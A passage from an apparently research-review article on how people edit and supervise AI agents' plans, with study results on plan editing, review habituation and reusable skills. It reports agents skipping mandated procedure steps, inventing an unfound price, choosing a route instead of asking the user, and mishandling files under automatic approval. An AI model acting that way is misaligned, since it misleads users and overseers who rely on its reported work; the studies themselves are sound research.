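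This one-prompt method beat JumpStarter on 31% of the combinations, and on 38% of those with simple household or administrative goals. For decluttering a home office, JumpStarter produced four overlapping drafts, when one checklist would have been better. The simulation can't replace human judgement, and its score combines several qualities besides the plan. Still, the advantage was 2.6 points in people's own ratings but 0.52 in a blind comparison, which suggests that people may have been rating the experience of planning as well as the plan.

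*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an agent that builds models from data, for example to predict food delivery times. MUSE groups the agent's log into readable steps and adds warnings about suspicious ones. Users can drag a step into the chat to ask about it, have MUSE check a result, or choose a suggested fix. Unlike Cocoa, MUSE shows the steps as the agent works, so people correct a record of the work instead of a plan made in advance.

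Fifteen people took part in three groups of five. The first group had the raw log and a chat box. The second had layered summaries and warnings like those in MUSE, but had to open other programs to check or fix anything. The third used MUSE. Each person did one task with Claude Opus 4.6 and another with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the experimenters checked every result.

| | Raw log and chat | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
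|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Average number of warnings resolved | No warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |

MUSE users felt more in control than either of the other groups (p < 0.001) and resolved more than three times as many warnings as the people with summaries. But they completed no more tasks than the summaries group and weren't significantly faster. The higher success rate seems to have come from making the agent's work readable and flagging possible problems, while the tools for fixing steps in place mainly added to the feeling of control. However, the difference between 5 and 9 successes could be chance (p ≈ 0.14), and because the summaries group succeeded nine times out of ten, MUSE had little room to do better.

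Workload ratings for effort, frustration and feeling hurried differed significantly between the three groups, but ratings for mental demand didn't (p = 0.15). If Chen and colleagues list the average confidence ratings in the same order as the groups, people with summaries were less confident in their results (2.6) than people with raw logs (4.2), although they succeeded almost twice as often. Confidence was highest with MUSE (5.8).

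### Different ways to edit the same plan

Users can edit an agent's plan by changing the steps by hand or by describing the change and letting a model make it. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, compared these methods using a prototype called AMBIPOM, which shows a plan as a graph next to a chat panel. Both versions in their user study had editable plans, so the study can't show whether editing works better than chatting.

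In the basic version, people could edit individual boxes and arrows by hand, or write a comment and have GPT-4o regenerate the whole plan. The advanced version also let them have the model regenerate only a selected part of the graph, and merge or split steps with or without the model's help.

Thirteen people from an industry research lab repaired plans that could contain errors and then used the plans to answer questions such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average. Each person answered four questions with each version. The table shows their average ratings out of 7.

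| Rating | Version | Text comments | Direct edits to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (lower is better) | Basic | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| | Advanced | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| The change matched what I intended | Basic | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| | Advanced | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Writing a comment took less effort than editing the graph, but editing matched people's intentions more closely. This is to be expected, because the software applies a manual edit exactly, while a model has to interpret a comment. One participant compared regenerating the whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin steps that already worked. People often used a comment for a large change and then fixed the details by hand.

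The additional tools didn't improve the results, although He and colleagues had predicted they would. People answered 71% of the questions correctly with the basic version (37 of 52) and 64% with the advanced one (33 of 52). Their plans were also slightly more complete with the basic version (2.90 out of 3, compared with 2.81). These differences are too small to show that the advanced tools did harm, and the paper reports them without significance tests because the sample was small.

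Participants checked results less as the sessions went on, and some sessions lasted almost three hours. Early on, they recalculated numbers and inspected the results of individual steps. Later, they were more willing to accept any answer that looked plausible, which is a problem for any tool that relies on the user to catch mistakes. Their trust also grew, from 3.6 out of 7 for LLM answers in general before the study to 5.5 for the model-assisted merging and splitting afterwards. These ratings answer different questions, so the size of the increase means little.

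### Why regenerating the whole plan worked better

He and colleagues also tested how well a model can carry out a requested change. They took 200 correct plans and broke them in various ways to make 1,150 faulty ones. For example, they might remove a step and then write an instruction to put it back. They compared three main ways of making the repair:

- The model regenerates the whole plan.
- The model regenerates only the selected steps, which must keep the same inputs and outputs so that they still fit the rest of the plan. In one version of this test, the model can also see the whole plan.
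- The model writes a list of edits, such as "add a step" or "connect these two steps", and the software applies them in order.

For 250 of the faulty plans, all for maths problems, He and colleagues ran the repaired version and checked the answer. The table shows how often the answer was correct, excluding repairs that the software couldn't apply.

| Repair needed | Whole plan | Selected steps only | Selected steps, whole plan visible | List of edits |
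|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge two steps in a sequence | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| **Overall** | **84.0%** | **54.5%** | **65.7%** | **55.3%** |

Every method worked about equally well for small changes of wording. The large differences came from repairs that change how steps connect. Suppose the Chicago plan lacks a step that adds the flight price from one part of the plan to the hotel price from another. If a model is given only the hotel steps, its input may not show that the flight price is available, and the steps it returns must keep the same inputs and outputs as the originals. A model that rewrites the whole plan can add the missing step and connect it to both prices.

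Showing the model the whole plan helped with the hardest repairs, so missing context was part of the problem. Letting the model change the inputs and outputs of the selected steps made the repairs worse, because the rest of the plan still relied on the old inputs and outputs. When the model could make these changes but wasn't shown the whole plan, accuracy fell to 18.7%.

Lists of edits, by contrast, fail because the model has to keep track of how the plan looks after each edit, so an early mistake can spoil the later ones. In 53 of the 250 cases, the list contained an edit that the software couldn't apply. Counting those cases as failures lowers the success rate from 55% to 44%.

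Regenerating the whole plan also left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average, so participants may have worried too much about losing good steps. But the benchmark gave the model perfect instructions, whereas real users sometimes ask for the wrong fix. The comparison also slightly favoured whole-plan regeneration, because its instructions named the exact steps to change, while the instructions for selected steps were vaguer and relied on the selection.

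In a further test, He and colleagues used plans with naturally occurring errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, produced 67 faulty or unreadable plans out of 200, while GPT-5-mini produced only 5. As models improve, users should have fewer broken plans to repair. They will still need to edit plans, because a logical plan can conflict with their preferences, for example by including a connecting flight for someone who hates connections.

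### Plan modes in coding agents

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes to a program before making them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a planning agent that writes a file with seven sections, including the goal, the steps, the risks and how to check the work. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments for revision. *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with agents, also lets users edit the text of the plan by hand before they click "Build".

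*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) evaluates a prototype plan mode for spreadsheets and compares it with Claude Code, VSCode's agent mode, Cursor, Cline and the spreadsheet agent Shortcut AI. All of them let users switch to planning and follow the agent's progress through the plan, but only the prototype lets users manipulate individual steps directly, so revising a plan in the other five is closer to chatting about it.

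*Waypoint* (2026) tested the effect of letting people edit the agent's plan directly. Sixteen people used both an existing plan mode and a tool in which they could challenge the agent's assumptions, edit each phase of the plan, and add conditions that the finished software had to meet. With the editable plan, they more often addressed how the software should behave and how to test it, and did so next to the relevant part of the plan. Both conditions had a visible plan, so the study is better evidence about editing than a comparison with plain chat would be. It suggests that an editable plan leads developers to state more of what they want, though more detailed requirements don't guarantee better software.

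*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question. It suggests checking in real projects whether changes with a plan file are accepted sooner and reversed less often than similar changes without one.

### Why control can rise while success does not

An editor makes it easy to change a step, but the user still has to know which step is wrong. In the AMBIPOM study, participants felt that their manual edits did almost exactly what they intended, yet they got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The analysts in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues declared a task finished too early 31 times. A plan to "filter products by Nivea" doesn't show that the data lists some Nivea products under other names, so a user who doesn't notice this will feel in control of an analysis that omits those products.

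A plan also determines only some of what an agent does. *The Default Trap* (2026) measured this by giving agents plans that set their priorities for finding information in retail and airline tasks. The plans strongly controlled which information the agents chose first, scoring between 82 and 100 points. But success rates changed by only −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points compared with having no plan, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The agent still had to make later decisions, use its tools correctly and stop at the right time. A user can therefore edit a step and see the agent follow it, but the task can still fail somewhere else.

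People may also rate their control higher because they have more controls. In the *Task-State Governance* experiment, participants rated their control over recovering from mistakes at 5.56 out of 7 with its interface and 4.63 with chat, although they watched identical recordings of the agent's work. These controls can also add effort. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people felt more in control when they could edit a robot's plan than when they had no plan (p = 0.007), but they reported a higher workload than when they could only read the plan (p = 0.002). Feng and colleagues cite a 248-person experiment on agents that plan before acting, in which involving users during execution improved performance but demanded a lot of mental effort.

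It's also possible that editing improves results in ways these studies couldn't detect. Most had fewer than 20 participants, and people using chat can often reach the same result by sending more messages. The studies also didn't measure how well results matched personal preferences. Kazemitabaar et al., Chen et al., and He et al. all judged results against standards the researchers had set. The Cocoa and JumpStarter studies let people pursue their own goals, but didn't have them list their preferences in advance and check the results against the list. If editing a plan mainly helps people get things they forgot to ask for, such as a direct flight, none of these five studies would have measured that benefit.

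## When editing a plan adds work and lowers its quality

People usually feel more in control of an agent when they can edit its plan, but their edits can make the plan worse. In an experiment with 248 people, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that editing raised workload and slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. Editing also didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones.

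### Four ways to supervise one agent

Each participant did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. It drafted a plan for each task, then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying euros.

He et al. varied two things independently. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept the draft. Some could approve or correct each action before the agent took it, while others let the agent act alone. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, and each person stayed in one group. All four groups had a plan, so the study tests the effects of user involvement and can't show whether having a plan is better than having none.

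The researchers had four hypotheses, so they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by four, to 1.25%. At that threshold, they calculated in advance that they needed 244 people for 80% power to detect a medium effect. For several groups, a medium effect means $f = 0.25$, where $f$ is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of scores within a group. With two equal groups, $f$ is half of $d$, so this corresponds to a $d$ of 0.5. They recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 248 after exclusions.

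That is far more participants than most interface studies have, but still few for judging a single task, on which each person either succeeds or fails. If about half of people succeed, comparing everyone who could edit the plan with everyone who couldn't will reliably detect only gaps of about 21 percentage points or more.

### Rating the plans and people's trust in them

The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5:

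| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The plan misses part of the task |
| 2 | It covers the task, but one step contains two actions, and this agent can carry out only one |
| 3 | At least one step calls for the wrong action |
| 4 | The actions are right, but some details are missing or wrong |
| 5 | The plan covers everything, with all the details |

Participants said whether they trusted that executing the plan could produce a correct outcome. Trust is calibrated when people trust good plans and distrust bad ones, which He and colleagues scored like this:

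$$\text{CT} = \mathbb{I}(\text{trust},\ q = 5) + \mathbb{I}(\text{no trust},\ q < 5)$$

Here $q$ is the plan's score, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. Two of the draft plans illustrate the four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm plan (scores 5) | Currency plan (scores 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **User trusts it** | 1 (rightly trusts a good plan) | 0 (trusts a bad plan) |
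| **User doesn't trust it** | 0 (rejects a good plan) | 1 (rightly rejects a bad plan) |

The average was about 0.50 in every group. Three of the six draft plans were correct, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 0.50. Most people came close to doing that. In the two groups that couldn't edit, the task averages imply that people trusted 87% of the defective plans and the same share of the correct ones.

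He et al. also report a strong correlation (0.72) between a plan's quality and calibrated trust, and conclude that people calibrate their trust when the plan is good. But this correlation would appear even if nobody could judge a plan, because people who trust every plan are right whenever the plan is good. The correlation between quality and trust itself was only 0.06.

The measure is also weak because it relies on a score for the plan's text, while the question was about the outcome. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake because the plan scored 3, but the agent working alone got the right result 78% of the time. The Japan plan scored 5, so trusting it counted as good judgement, even though the agent working alone succeeded only 6% of the time.

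Participants also said whether they trusted the execution, and their answers were compared with the actual result. Calibrated trust was higher, at 0.64 to 0.66, but again almost the same in all four groups. In the currency task, the agent made only one of the two exchanges for everyone in the fully automatic group, yet about half trusted the outcome.

### The effort of editing

On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people who could edit the plan reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Separate groups often give similar workload ratings even when one has the harder task, so this difference is fairly good evidence that editing adds work. The people who both edited the plan and checked the actions took so long that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected thirty.

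Editing also made people less confident in the plan. That would have been useful if they had mainly doubted the defective plans, but the calibrated trust scores provide no evidence that they did.

Nobody in the experiment had to write a prompt or rewrite one after a bad result. The experiment therefore shows that editing a plan is more work than accepting it, but editing could still be less work than correcting an agent by chat.

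### Repairing one plan and breaking another

The results differed a lot between tasks. In each pair of figures below, the first is for people who let the agent act alone and the second is for people who checked its actions.

| Task | Flaw in the draft | Draft score | Score after editing | Correct results with the draft | Correct results after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two exchanges in one step | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0%, 0% | 10%, 13% |
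| Pay credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78%, 72% | 66%, 75% |
| Book TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44%, 42% | 36%, 52% |
| Set alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95%, 89% | 75%, 82% |
| Book flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98%, 91% | 92%, 90% |
| Plan Japan trip | None | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6%, 23% | 3%, 22% |
| **Average** | | **3.8** | **3.6, 3.7** | **54%, 53%** | **47%, 56%** |

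Editing helped with the currency task, where the draft plan could never succeed because it put two exchanges in one step and the agent took only one action per step. The user had to split that step in two. Only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit got a correct result, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action rule and each top-rated plan earned a small bonus. The flaw is specific to this agent, because many agents can take several actions to complete one step.

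Editing made results worse on the alarm task. The draft plan was correct, and 92% of the people who had to accept it got the right result, compared with 79% of those who could change it. Across all the tasks, people deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. One line of the alarm plan contains the time and the days of the week, but it begins "Get the alarm setting information", which sounds like filler, so someone tidying up the plan could easily delete it. This is a guess, because He and colleagues don't report which lines people removed, but one participant did call the plans "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way". Others asked for an undo button.

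Average quality fell partly because of the scale. Half of the drafts already had the top score, so editing could lower their scores but not raise them. However, the true fall was probably a little larger than the measured one, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the six drafts was low-quality, so this rule could only exclude people who were able to edit.

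The two editing groups also differed from each other, with alarm plans averaging 4.3 and 4.8, though both edited with the same tools. The second group also checked the agent's actions, so its members could have learned from earlier tasks how the agent turns steps into actions. The difference could also be due to chance.

Worse plans didn't always lead to worse results. People who edited the plan and then let the agent run on its own had the lowest average success (47%), while people who edited the plan and also checked the agent's actions had the highest (56%). Neither figure differs significantly from the others. Editing significantly lowered success only on the alarm task.

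### Good plans that still failed

He et al. found that 235 (33%) of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong. In 48.5% it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in 2.6% it chose the wrong action.

Most of the failures probably came from the Japan trip. Among people who had to accept the draft, that task accounts for about 108 of the 125 failures with a top-rated plan. The plan instructed the agent to show the user the possible routes and ask them to choose one, but the agent tended to choose a route itself, and one that didn't match the request. Users could not have caught this mistake by reading the plan more carefully. Checking the actions raised success from about 5% to 22%, but most people still let the wrong route through. Checking had no significant benefit on any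 other task.

The TV repair example shows that a flaw in a plan can be hard to see. The last step was to send the user the reservation number, but the agent had no tool for that. In He et al.'s example, it booked the repair a second time. To spot the problem, a user would have had to compare the plan with the list of available tools.

Newer research still finds that execution is a weak point for agents. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested agents that first choose a type of plan and then carry it out. The largest gains came from matching the method of execution to the type of plan, which raised success on a set of simulated household tasks from 48% to 92%.

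### Stronger models and a comparison without a plan

The participants in He and colleagues' study followed instructions such as "set an alarm for every weekday morning at 7:30". They had no preferences that the agent didn't know about, and a wrong alarm would not have affected them. If someone had changed the plan to suit their own habits, the researchers would have marked the change as an error. The study therefore shows how well people can find and fix errors in an agent's plan, but provides little evidence on whether editing helps them get what they personally want.

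A more recent experiment, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, comes closer to comparing a plan with a prompt. It had 24 people build spreadsheets with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each person used the agent both with and without a plan mode. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then drafted an editable plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. With plan mode, people needed less refinement afterwards and rated the tool more highly, but the finished spreadsheets did not differ notably.

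With a better model and a much shorter plan, editing did no visible harm, but the results were no better. The researchers attribute the higher ratings to how people interacted with the tool, including the clarifying questions. The study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the plan.

*Waypoint* cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 coding-agent runs, in which suitable plans helped agents fix more problems, but poor plans were worse than no plan. In *Waypoint*'s own experiment, developers felt more in control with its editable plans but spent longer reviewing them.

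### Why a sensible process reassures people

He et al. suggest that people trusted bad plans because the plans looked good. Each plan had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found the same tendency when people reviewed finished work. In one of their three studies, 12 people judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They saw its work as a flowchart, as text with links to evidence, or as a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

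Each percentage comes from only 23 judgements, and each display came with different questions, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. But the explanation makes sense, because a flowchart can show that the agent looked up a price and then multiplied it without showing that the price was for the wrong day.

The last study used answers from GPT-5 and tested a display that combined a checklist with links to the agent's detailed log. The 12 new participants spotted errors faster than with the ordinary log, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77%, compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The green ticks may have reassured them, since the checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log recorded it as met.

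### When approval becomes a habit

People also review less carefully with repetition. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Plan reviews can be cursory too. Before building *Waypoint*, its designers interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. One practitioner had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or planned to inspect the code later. That can be a sensible use of time, but another practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

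Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this habit in records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Higher approval would be reasonable if the agents improved over the seven months studied. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, but they note that the rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period.

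Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may keep approving because they are tired or rushed, not because they trust the agent more. An agent that treats each approval as a sign of trust would then ask less often when its user has stopped paying attention.

Some users turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A plan groups many actions into one decision, but a user who approves a dozen plans a day could also stop reviewing them.

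### When inspection pays

A user who reviews a plan spends time and may repair a bad plan, but may also break a good one. Reviewing is worth it if:

$$p\,r\,C > t + (1 - p)\,b\,C$$

Here $p$ is the chance the plan is wrong, $r$ is the chance the user repairs a wrong plan, $b$ is the chance the user breaks a correct one, $C$ is the loss from a failed task and $t$ is the loss from time spent reviewing.

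The experiment by He and colleagues gives rough values for $r$ and $b$. Editing rescued about 12% of attempts at the currency task and spoiled about 14% of attempts at the alarm task. At those rates, reviewing would help only if more than about 54% of plans were wrong, even if it took no time. This figure is only an illustration, because it comes from the two tasks where editing made the clearest difference. Modern models make far fewer mistakes. In the AMBIPOM tests, GPT-5-mini produced 5 faulty plans out of 200. Asking users to proofread every plan for logical errors is therefore likely to waste their time, and may do harm.

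The first condition for useful inspection is that an error is likely. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks during a task by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, checks at the scheduled points cut the total time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error, so people would save less time with a more reliable agent. The study tested checks of actions rather than plans, but a mistake in a plan is about as early as an error can be, so the results favour reviewing the plan before a long task.

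For editing to help, the error must also be visible in the plan. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people could edit the plan before the agent calculated the savings from an annual aquarium pass. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were still wrong, most commonly because the agent couldn't find the children's price and made up an estimate. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. No plan written in advance would have listed that estimate. For errors like this, it makes more sense to check the result or have the agent report its assumptions as it makes them.

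Finally, the user has to know something the agent doesn't. One of *Waypoint*'s interviewees described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction buried in another team's documentation. A reviewer who knew about the restriction could have rejected the plan in seconds, but anyone else could have missed the problem even after an hour of reading. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a web agent with editable plans, likewise hypothesizes that reviewing helps when a request is ambiguous or when the user can contribute their own knowledge.

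The Chicago trip meets all three conditions. An agent that has never been told the user prefers direct flights will probably choose the wrong one, the plan visibly includes the step "choose the cheapest flight", and only the user knows that step is wrong. This user is much more likely to make the right correction than the people proofreading the currency plan, and less likely to introduce an error.

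A plan that is probably fine can still be worth reviewing when a mistake would be serious. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, people often verified answers that mattered to them and usually accepted everyday ones unchecked. That is a reasonable way to divide limited attention, as long as users can tell which tasks are important. A wrong restaurant suggestion does little harm, but a non-refundable flight is worth checking just before the agent pays, even if the user has already approved the plan.

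## Whether agents follow a saved workflow and carry it to new tasks

Correcting a plan is easier to justify if the user can save and reuse it. For example, the user could reuse the corrected Chicago workflow, with its direct flights and hotel reviews, for a weekend in Denver. This works only if the agent follows the saved steps and the steps suit the new trip. Recent models follow most written procedures, though they sometimes skip the steps and still give the right answer. There is less evidence about whether workflows help with new tasks, because the largest gains come from workflows fitted closely to the tasks that researchers then tested.

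### Text, code or flowchart

A saved workflow can be a list of sentences, a short program or a flowchart. *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the format matters, using procedures for 51 situations, such as helping a customer search for an apartment, each written in all three formats. The model read the flowcharts in Mermaid, a text notation that software can draw as boxes and arrows. GPT-4 played the customer, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the conversation had met all the customer's goals.

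The table shows the results for GPT-4o. For the last column, the agent saw a correct conversation up to some point and chose only the next action. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's tool calls that were correct with the share of the correct calls that it made.

| Workflow | Conversations that met every goal | Choosing the next tool call (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 66.3 |
| Text | 41.7% | 69.1 |
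| Code | 43.2% | 69.0 |
| Flowchart | 42.7% | 75.5 |

Any workflow was better than none, but the three formats were within 1.5 points of each other on whole conversations. Flowcharts were clearly better only for choosing the next action. Xiao and colleagues conclude that flowcharts offer the best trade-off, partly because people can read and edit them easily, but they didn't test this with users. The models are now old and their success rates are of historical interest, but the small differences between formats suggest that users can pick whichever one they find easiest to check.

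### Right answers without the procedure

The standard operating procedures that companies write for routine work, such as registering patients or checking new business customers, are also workflows, usually with more conditions than a trip plan. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such procedures, each with tools for looking up the necessary data. The two types of agent tested in the paper completed only 27% and 48% of the tasks. Later models did much better. In a later version of the benchmark, Claude 4 Opus reached 72.4%, though the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached only 63.3%.

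Those scores count correct answers, and an agent can get the answer right without following the procedure. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured the two separately in 15,475 trials with four open-weight models in July and August 2026. The agent received either the whole procedure in its prompt or one step at a time from a server, which released the next step only after the agent had reported a result. The wording was the same in both conditions. A trial counted as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

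| Model | Followed the whole procedure in a prompt | Followed it one step at a time | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

Calling half of the expected tools is a lenient standard for following a procedure. When the standard was calling every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowered the scores of the two strongest models, GLM 5 from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. Releasing one step at a time therefore seems to stop agents from ignoring a procedure altogether, but it doesn't reliably make a capable agent more thorough.

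Agents ignored the procedure most often when checking business customers. With the whole procedure in its prompt, Kimi K2.5 got 71 of 90 cases right, but in 34 of those 71 it called fewer than half of the expected tools. When it was given one step at a time, it got only 54 right, but it called at least half of the expected tools in all 54. A bank that must prove it carried out the checks would prefer the step-by-step version, even though it produced fewer correct answers.

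The Chicago user could face the same problem. An agent might recommend a good hotel without opening any reviews, and the user would have no reason to suspect this until the agent later made a bad guess.

### When following the steps makes things worse

An agent that follows a procedure closely also repeats the procedure's mistakes. One customer-service procedure led agents to escalate a complaint before considering whether it had been resolved. Agents that received one step at a time did 14 points worse than those that could see the whole procedure. Reordering these steps cut the gap to 4 points.

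Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task from their main results because a faulty barcode tool gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 used the tool as instructed when it received one step at a time, and got 45% of the answers right. When it could see the whole procedure, it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from the input data, which raised its score to 57%.

Agents also do worse on branching procedures when they see only the current step. Success while following the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 points on a video classification task and 14.0 points on one version of a referral-abuse detection task. An agent planning a trip could have similar trouble if it were given only the step "choose a flight", without being told that the same budget had to cover a hotel. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model had to process the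 growing conversation again at every step.

Clearer wording made a bigger difference than how the procedures were delivered. DeepSeek V3.2 got 61% of the answers right with the original procedures in its prompt, and 83% after a rewrite. Adding words such as "MUST" had almost no effect in early tests. The successful rewrite also named the exact tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. Similarly, "reject hotels with several recent complaints about noise" would probably help an agent more than "read recent guest reviews".

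These figures may slightly overstate how well step-by-step delivery works. Schabert and Peters used logs from the step-by-step version to correct the rewritten procedures on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. The tools also returned prepared results, so the agents never had to deal with a website that had changed.

### Saving procedures as skills

Many agents now let people save procedures as skills. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. The agent reads a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions if they seem relevant. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), every major agent harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and files) now supports it.

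The Chicago user could save the corrected plan as a skill called "weekend trips". But most research is on skills that contain specialist knowledge, such as how to detect a network intrusion. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Human contributors supplied the skills, and scripts checked the results.

Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination of model and harness improved. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 45.7% to 54.1%, so strong models can still benefit from written procedures. The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than it would be on ordinary tasks, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

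In three of the combinations, agents wrote their own skills for a task before trying to solve it, and their success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing that they needed for the task, and some followed mistakes they had confidently written down. An agent that writes a procedure before attempting a task can include only what it already knows, just as the first draft of the Chicago plan contained nothing new about the user.

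The most comprehensive skills raised success by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for short skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them, often because the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 runs out of 54, so some of the drops could be due to chance.

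*SkillCenter* (2026) tested whether extra text improves results regardless of its content by also giving agents irrelevant skills of the same length. Skills that the system found by keyword search never did better than the irrelevant ones. When the agent received the one skill it needed, the skill was decisive only if the model lacked the knowledge in it. Personal preferences, such as a user's dislike of changing planes, should easily meet that condition, but the experiment didn't test them.

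### Finding and adapting the right skill

In *SkillsBench*, each task came with the skills it needed. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 of these tasks under gradually more realistic conditions. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available | Success |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with instructions to open them all | 55.4% |
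| The right skills, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A collection of 34,000 that included the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same collection without the right ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Even when the agent had only the right skills, it opened all of them in just 49% of runs. The condition without the right skills is the closest to a test of transfer, because the agent had to adapt general procedures not written for the task. These procedures raised success by only 3 points. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with such skills than with none.

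Liu and colleagues also argue that the benchmark's skills fit its tasks too well. One task is to find the days on which rivers flooded. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days, which together are almost a solution. The current version of *SkillsBench* rejects skills that give away an answer. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that some tasks and skills have changed between versions, so results from different papers aren't directly comparable.

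Agents can recover some of the benefit by adapting the skills they find. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched for skills and revised them to suit the task, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark that comes with no skills, rose from 57.7% to 65.5%.

Choosing the right skill gets harder for an agent as the collection grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which an agent chose correctly 96–98% of the time from 16 to 32 skills, but only 64% of the time from 256. Most people planning trips will have far fewer saved workflows than that and can name the one they want. The agent may still not follow the whole workflow, however. *SkillCoach* (2026) found that skills raised success but did not guarantee that agents carried out the key steps.

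### Learning a workflow from the agent's own runs

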